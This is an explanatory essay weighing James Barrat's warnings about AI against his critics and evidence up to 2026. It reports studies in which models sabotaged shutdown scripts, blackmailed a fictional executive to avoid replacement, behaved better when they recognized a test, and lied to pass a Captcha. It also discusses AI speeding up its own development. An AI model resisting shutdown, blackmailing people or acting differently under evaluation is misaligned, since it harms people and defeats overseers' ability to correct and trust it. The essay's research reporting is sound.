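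It may have been hard to work out how to make AI safe before building it, as Barrat proposed, because today's language models did not exist to be studied in 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Barrat recommended to readers in 2017, tried to do this. In 2026 Barrat said that MIRI had worked on the problem for 20 years and that "they haven't gotten anywhere". This harsh verdict on MIRI is also evidence against his own remedy.

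He had more success with his call in the Smithsonian interview for an AI version of the 1970s Asilomar meeting, where biologists who had suspended some of their genetic experiments agreed on safety rules. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, in California, where they drew up 23 principles, including one that developers should not cut corners on safety in order to compete. Unlike the biologists, the AI developers had not suspended work beforehand.

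Some of the funding Barrat asked for in the HuffPost essay has arrived. In 2023 Britain set up a government institute to study and test advanced AI, with initial funding of about £100 million. Companies also employ safety researchers, but their promises haven't always lasted. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence, but it dissolved the team in May 2024. In 2026 Barrat was still asking for "massive amounts of research".

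Since his first book, Barrat has wanted AI regulated by something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He wrongly told WXXI that a country needs the agency's approval before it can start up a nuclear plant. National regulators license power plants, and the agency's inspectors mainly check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. His proposal is closer to the way governments certify aircraft. He also compared AI with cars and electric toys, which have to pass tests, while AI developers don't have to meet any standards.

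By 2026 this was no longer quite true. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. In September 2025 California passed a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The British institute has tested several leading models before release, with the companies' consent. But none of these measures works like an aircraft certificate, because a company can still release a model without a regulator's approval.

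Barrat expected public pressure to bring about all these remedies. In 2017 he argued that if enough people were informed, they would force businesses to build AI with safety in mind and would "vote for measures that promote AI stewardship". People are now much better informed, but the pressure has achieved far less than he hoped. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Musk, signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause. Gray wrote that summer that competition between companies and countries left no chance of a pause, and he was right. In 2026 the WXXI host said that AI was extremely unpopular and that politics might change within a year or two. Barrat replied that he had expected that by now. He blamed politicians who don't read and companies that have "bought the regulators", and doubted that anything short of an accident would bring a change of course.

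His demands have grown accordingly. When the host asked whether the first step was to unplug AI, Barrat said he had "no reservation" about it. He would keep AI away from children, critical infrastructure and the internet, and stop everything until an inspection agency was in place. He also wanted a "Los Alamos project" for safe AI, which seems at odds with his regret that fission was developed in secret, since Los Alamos was itself a secret project.

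### From the 2023 preface to *The Intelligence Explosion*

The Bookseller (2023) reported that the first British edition of *Our Final Invention* came out in July 2023, with a preface that opens with Hinton's departure from Google. In a statement for the announcement, Barrat accused a few tech companies of holding humanity's fate hostage by spreading AI that would soon be able to improve its own intelligence. He made the same argument in 2013, but the companies he blames now sell a product that readers can try.

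The preface also contains a new kind of evidence. In the passage that Gray quotes, Barrat says that many skills of the models behind ChatGPT, such as writing programs and poetry, "were unplanned". He also lists harmful surprises. One model lied to get past a Captcha test (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), others professed love or asked for freedom, and one contributed to a suicide. Some of these were less surprising than he suggests. The Captcha lie happened in a safety test of GPT-4, whose testers were looking for that sort of behavior. Although nobody planned for early language models to program, OpenAI was training models on computer code well before GPT-4. But he is right that developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, a point that wasn't available to him in 2013.

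Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* followed in September 2025. Judging by its chapter list, his old thesis is still at the center, with three of the thirteen chapters on the explosion and another on alignment, the problem of giving machines goals that fit human ones. Earlier chapters cover present-day AI, including one called "unreliable, unpredictable, and illegal" and another called "Generative AI on trial". Blinkist's summary of the book lists bias, made-up answers, copyright disputes and lost jobs among its themes. In the month the book appeared, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

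These additions don't all support the thesis. A chatbot that invents a source is doing its job badly, whereas Barrat fears superintelligence because it would be too capable. He connects the two in *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, a signed summary of the book, arguing that the makers of these systems can't explain how they arrive at their answers and that today's "unpredictable, sometimes baffling AI" is a preview of bigger risks. The connection holds for made-up answers and unplanned skills, but copyright and jobs would be worth arguing about even if no machine ever became more intelligent than people.

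The chatbot errors may also make the book seem dated. In November 2026 Mollick wrote that the newest models' main weaknesses were no longer simple mistakes and made-up answers. Barrat's remark in the summary that AI has never demonstrated common sense was already hard to defend in 2025.

Barrat's outlook became darker over time. In the Smithsonian interview he said that AI programmers wanted to help, and that many more would join them once the dangers became widely known. In 2017 his forecast was still conditional. He said that if "we fail" and the machines don't care about us, "we will not survive." His forecast in *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025) was no longer conditional. The Publishers Weekly review quotes him as writing that there is "some hope in these pages but not much", and that he doesn't "think we're going to make it". The reviewer thought the book "frightens more than it convinces"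 and complained that it offered few other points of view. Barrat's own summary is much milder, and ends with a call for oversight, regulation and transparency "if we want to stay in control".

In the 2026 interview he said that it was "practically too late now" and that he felt bad for his children. He said he used to "try to be measured about this" but gave up because nobody with the power to change course was doing much. When a listener objected that China and Russia would carry on whatever America did, Barrat answered that China presumably wants to survive too, and predicted that the two countries would cooperate once they were frightened enough.

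## Where Barrat and his critics disagree, and the evidence since

Gary Marcus, Peter McCluskey and Seth Baum reviewed Barrat's first book and answered him by name. Others answered the same argument as made by other people. The programmer Maciej Ceglowski argued against Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the law professor Ryan Calo and the economist Scott Sumner wrote about the public alarm in general.

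### Do capable machines acquire a drive to survive?

Marcus thought in 2013 that Barrat had made a strong case for being at least a little worried. But he disputed Barrat's claim, taken from Omohundro, that a robot built to play chess would protect itself and seek resources. Marcus pointed out that machines already played superb chess, and that IBM's Deep Blue had shown no tendency to acquire anything. He then partly withdrew the objection, because a machine's goals might change as it got smarter, and once computers could reprogram themselves, nobody could simply dismiss the risk. He concluded that Barrat was right to raise the question.

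Deep Blue is weak evidence either way, because Omohundro's claim doesn't cover ordinary chess programs. But this defense left Barrat with a claim that nobody could test in 2013, because nobody had built the kind of machine it covers.

Ceglowski challenged the same step in a talk on his site, Idle Words. He argued that complex minds probably have complex motives and that intelligence doesn't imply ambition. His example was a roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who did little except play World of Warcraft. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that a company can have an intricate organization and still pursue one simple goal, such as maximizing its value. It grants that the roommate shows limited ambitions are possible, but adds that developers would have to work out how to build machines that way, and that there is more profit in machines that solve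 more problems. This is a good answer, though it replaces a prediction about machines with one about what companies will choose to build.

McCluskey raised a subtler doubt in *Book review*, on his blog Bayesian Investor. He asked whether a superintelligent machine would follow a narrow reading of its instructions or work out what its makers meant and do that. He could imagine either, and complained that Barrat, like most people in the debate, jumped to the answer that suited him. Language models are now good at working out what people mean, which settles half of the question. Researchers have tested the other half, whether the models then do what people mean.

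Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, ran the most direct test in 2025. It gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they finished. In an early round, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 out of 100 runs when instructed to allow it, and in 79 out of 100 without that instruction. Palisade then ran a larger version with thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. Results varied widely by model, but some interfered up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

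Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the early version and read the models' reasoning. They concluded that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they added that the shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished. Palisade also tried clearer instructions and found that some models still resisted. Resistance increased when Palisade told a model that it would never run again. That looks more like self-preservation, although the statement could also prompt the model to act out a familiar science fiction plot.

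The Google DeepMind explanation weakens Omohundro's argument less than it first appears to, because his chess robot also resists shutdown only so that it can keep doing its job. The stronger evidence against Barrat is that some of these models stopped resisting once their instructions were clarified, so "They'll fight us to survive" describes them poorly.

In June 2025, Anthropic tested how models respond to the threat of being replaced rather than shut down. It put sixteen models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, and said it knew of no such behavior in real use.

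A few weeks later, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticized this line of research, comparing it to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. The comparison is fair to some of the work. But one of Anthropic's results suggests that an artificial setting can also hide misbehavior. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it said it was being tested. (The runs were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the groups may differ in other ways.) The same problem makes good results hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that September that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever misbehaved in such scenarios, but also that it often recognized tests.

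A better experiment would compare models that were trained the same way but differ in capability. Each would have a job to finish and a clear order to let people switch it off, and would show no sign of recognizing that it was being tested. If resistance to shutdown grew with capability, Barrat would be right about the drive. If clear orders kept eliminating the resistance in increasingly capable models, Marcus's doubt would have been more accurate.

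### Will self-improvement run away?

Ceglowski granted more than most skeptics do. He accepted that machines could think in principle and that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. His quarrel was with the loop in which a machine keeps making itself smarter, and he had several objections to it:

- Nobody can define intelligence except by pointing to people, so it may not be a quantity that a machine can maximize.
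- A brain surgeon can't find the part of the brain that is good at surgery, improve it and repeat. An AI may be just as interconnected.
- AI succeeds by pouring huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks. After training there is nothing obvious to adjust, short of training again on more data.
- Children need years in the world to become intelligent, and an AI would have to learn from people at human speed.
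- Intelligence belongs to whole civilizations. Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a chip.

He also doubted that a smarter machine would achieve its goals. As examples, he said that Stephen Hawking couldn't have persuaded his cat to get into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed in a campaign against emus in the 1930s.

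MIRI's reply is strongest on the surgeon and the island. A person who discovers a better kind of neuron can't install it, but a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can install the change and restart. A data center can also run many copies of one program, which share whatever any of them learns. As for the cat, people are much easier to hire, persuade or blackmail than cats, and a program could do this with just an internet connection. MIRI had less to say about how AI worked in 2016. It allowed that Ceglowski might be right, and argued only that this was no reason to put off safety research.

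McCluskey addressed a narrower objection to Barrat himself. He thought the book's weakest claim was that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours. Many people who had worked on AGI considered this too improbable to deserve much attention, and Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. McCluskey asked why Barrat ignored the possibility that a machine would take years to pass human level.

So far AI has improved itself much more as McCluskey imagined than as Barrat did. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes systems that help researchers design their successors, generate training data and find bugs. People then train a new model, which takes far longer than the few minutes Barrat's Busy Child needed to rewrite itself. Ceglowski was right that better models would come from more training, but wrong to think this would prevent AI from helping to improve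 itself, because AI can help with the training.

The best estimate of how much AI helps to develop AI comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year.

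However, other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. These figures all concern well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real work. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

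Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based a new forecast largely on this estimate. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (They added roughly 80 percent of the extra 0.9 to 1.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. All of them now expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

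They tried several methods, and most pointed to 2027, with one simple extrapolation giving mid-2028. Several of the methods use figures from Anthropic, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The results also depend heavily on the starting number. If METR's 1.4 is right instead of 1.9, the same arithmetic gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.3.

The group's record is mixed, too. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. They deserve credit for publishing the grade. But forecasters who had overestimated the pace of progress then moved their dates forward sharply based on one report.

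A month before, Google DeepMind had reached a very different conclusion about its own work. The first finding on the subject in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

AI can write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up its research very much end-to-end. If writing code takes up a quarter of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 77.5 percent as long as before, so it goes only about 1.3 times as fast. Waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next take as long as ever.

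On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he also connected it with a faster launch schedule. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. His statement isn't necessarily a reversal of the October report, which covered only Argon, the first of the four, and Google could release versions faster without making each one better than the trend would predict. Faisal's article also makes clear that Kavukcuoglu did not say the loop runs without people. Each statement suited its audience, since a company has reason to sound calm in a safety report and impressive in a newspaper interview.

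METR's estimate deserves more weight than either of Google's statements, because outsiders made it after looking at internal data. It is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one leading company, but not yet evidence of an intelligence explosion. A steady 1.7-fold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into about six, which is enormous, but an explosion requires the speed-up itself to keep growing. The AI Futures Project put the speed-up at 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November in one version of its model, but two estimates are too few to establish a trend.

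Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues), an account of an expert workshop held in July 2025, reports that some observers expect full automation to bring rapid acceleration, while others see AI as one more software tool. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability benchmarks may not show which view is right and proposes other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of labor. If several companies let outsiders measure the speed-up due to AI every six months, using the same method and adjusting for extra computing power, two or three years of results should be enough to show whether it keeps growing, which would favor Barrat, or levels off, which would favor Ceglowski.

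### Do famous names count as evidence?

In a 2017 paper on AI policy, Calo argued that the alarm about AI came mostly from people with no training in the field. He didn't think AI threatened human existence in the foreseeable future, and he worried that talk of an apocalypse would distract policymakers from harms AI was already doing. His complaint fits four of the five people Barrat named in the HuffPost essay, including Hawking, whose knowledge of black holes gave him no special insight into machine learning.

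The exception is the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2014 article and so was expressing his own concern. He was also less isolated than Calo's argument suggests. MIRI's January 2017 reply to Ceglowski lists Russell in a footnote with nine other researchers whose involvement made the subject look respectable. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

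But a list of ten can't show what most researchers think. Baum admitted in his Scientific American review, *Our Final Invention*, that most of them dismissed the idea of an AI takeover. He took the risk seriously anyway, because he couldn't rule it out and thought it much more probable than a major asteroid impact, which already got some attention from NASA. (Baum disclosed that he knew Barrat personally and advised MIRI without pay.)

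McCluskey's criticism is the most damaging to Barrat on this point. He found Barrat "insufficiently curious" about why many experts disagreed, and too quick to dismiss them as unable or unwilling to think clearly. In McCluskey's experience, critics who ignore one step of the argument have often thought about a different step and rejected it, so the rest no longer matters to them. As an example of Barrat's own reasoning, he cites Barrat's insistence that Google must have an AGI project, although its research director, Peter Norvig, denied it. Barrat's only evidence was that Google would find AGI desirable. Google bought DeepMind, which was openly trying to build AGI, a few months after the book came out, so Barrat's guess turned out well even though his reason for it was poor.

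Sumner argued on Econlib in March 2017 that disagreement among experts is itself a reason to worry about AI. He was responding to an article that had asked seventeen experts about the risk, and in particular to the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought AI no scarier than the people behind it. Sumner noticed that a journalist could make long lists of both very smart people who were worried and very smart people who weren't. In economics, he wrote, lists like that mean that nobody knows enough to say who is right, and if the same is true of a threat to human existence, people ought to be very worried.

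This is a better argument than Barrat's appeal to eminent people, since it doesn't require anyone to trust Hawking over Caplan. It justifies taking the danger seriously but says little about how large the danger is. Sumner weakened it in the comments. One reader objected that Sumner's worried experts were a physicist, a philosopher and two technologists who hadn't worked much on AI. Sumner answered that calm among people in the field wouldn't reassure him, because he would expect them to be calm even if there were hidden dangers. That may be so, but if he gives their calm no weight, it is hard to see how expert opinion could ever reassure him.

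Calo's version of the complaint has since become much harder to defend. Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. Bengio signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI without goals of its own. Hinton and Bengio know the technology as well as anyone does, but so does LeCun, who has called the idea that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

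Surveys avoid the problem of choosing which experts to cite. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The typical answer was about 5 percent. Barrat's worry is therefore common in the field, but few researchers share his near-certainty.

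MIRI argued in its reply to Ceglowski that once people have heard an argument, they needn't give much weight to who believes it. This works for anyone who can judge the argument, but most readers can't tell whether an AI speed-up of 1.7 will grow or fade. For them, the opinions of people like Hinton and LeCun remain some of the best evidence available, even though those opinions conflict.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts came closest to what McCluskey asked for. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea behind Omohundro's basic AI drives, and the least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. That is a problem for anyone who cites expert calm as proof that the argument has failed. Unfamiliarity may make experts calm, but people who are already worried probably also read more about the danger. Researchers could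 separate the two explanations by picking experts at random to study the best arguments on both sides, then comparing their views a few months later with those of experts who hadn't. If the first group moved clearly in one direction, informed opinion would count as evidence, but if they stayed as divided as before, readers could learn very little from Barrat's list of names.
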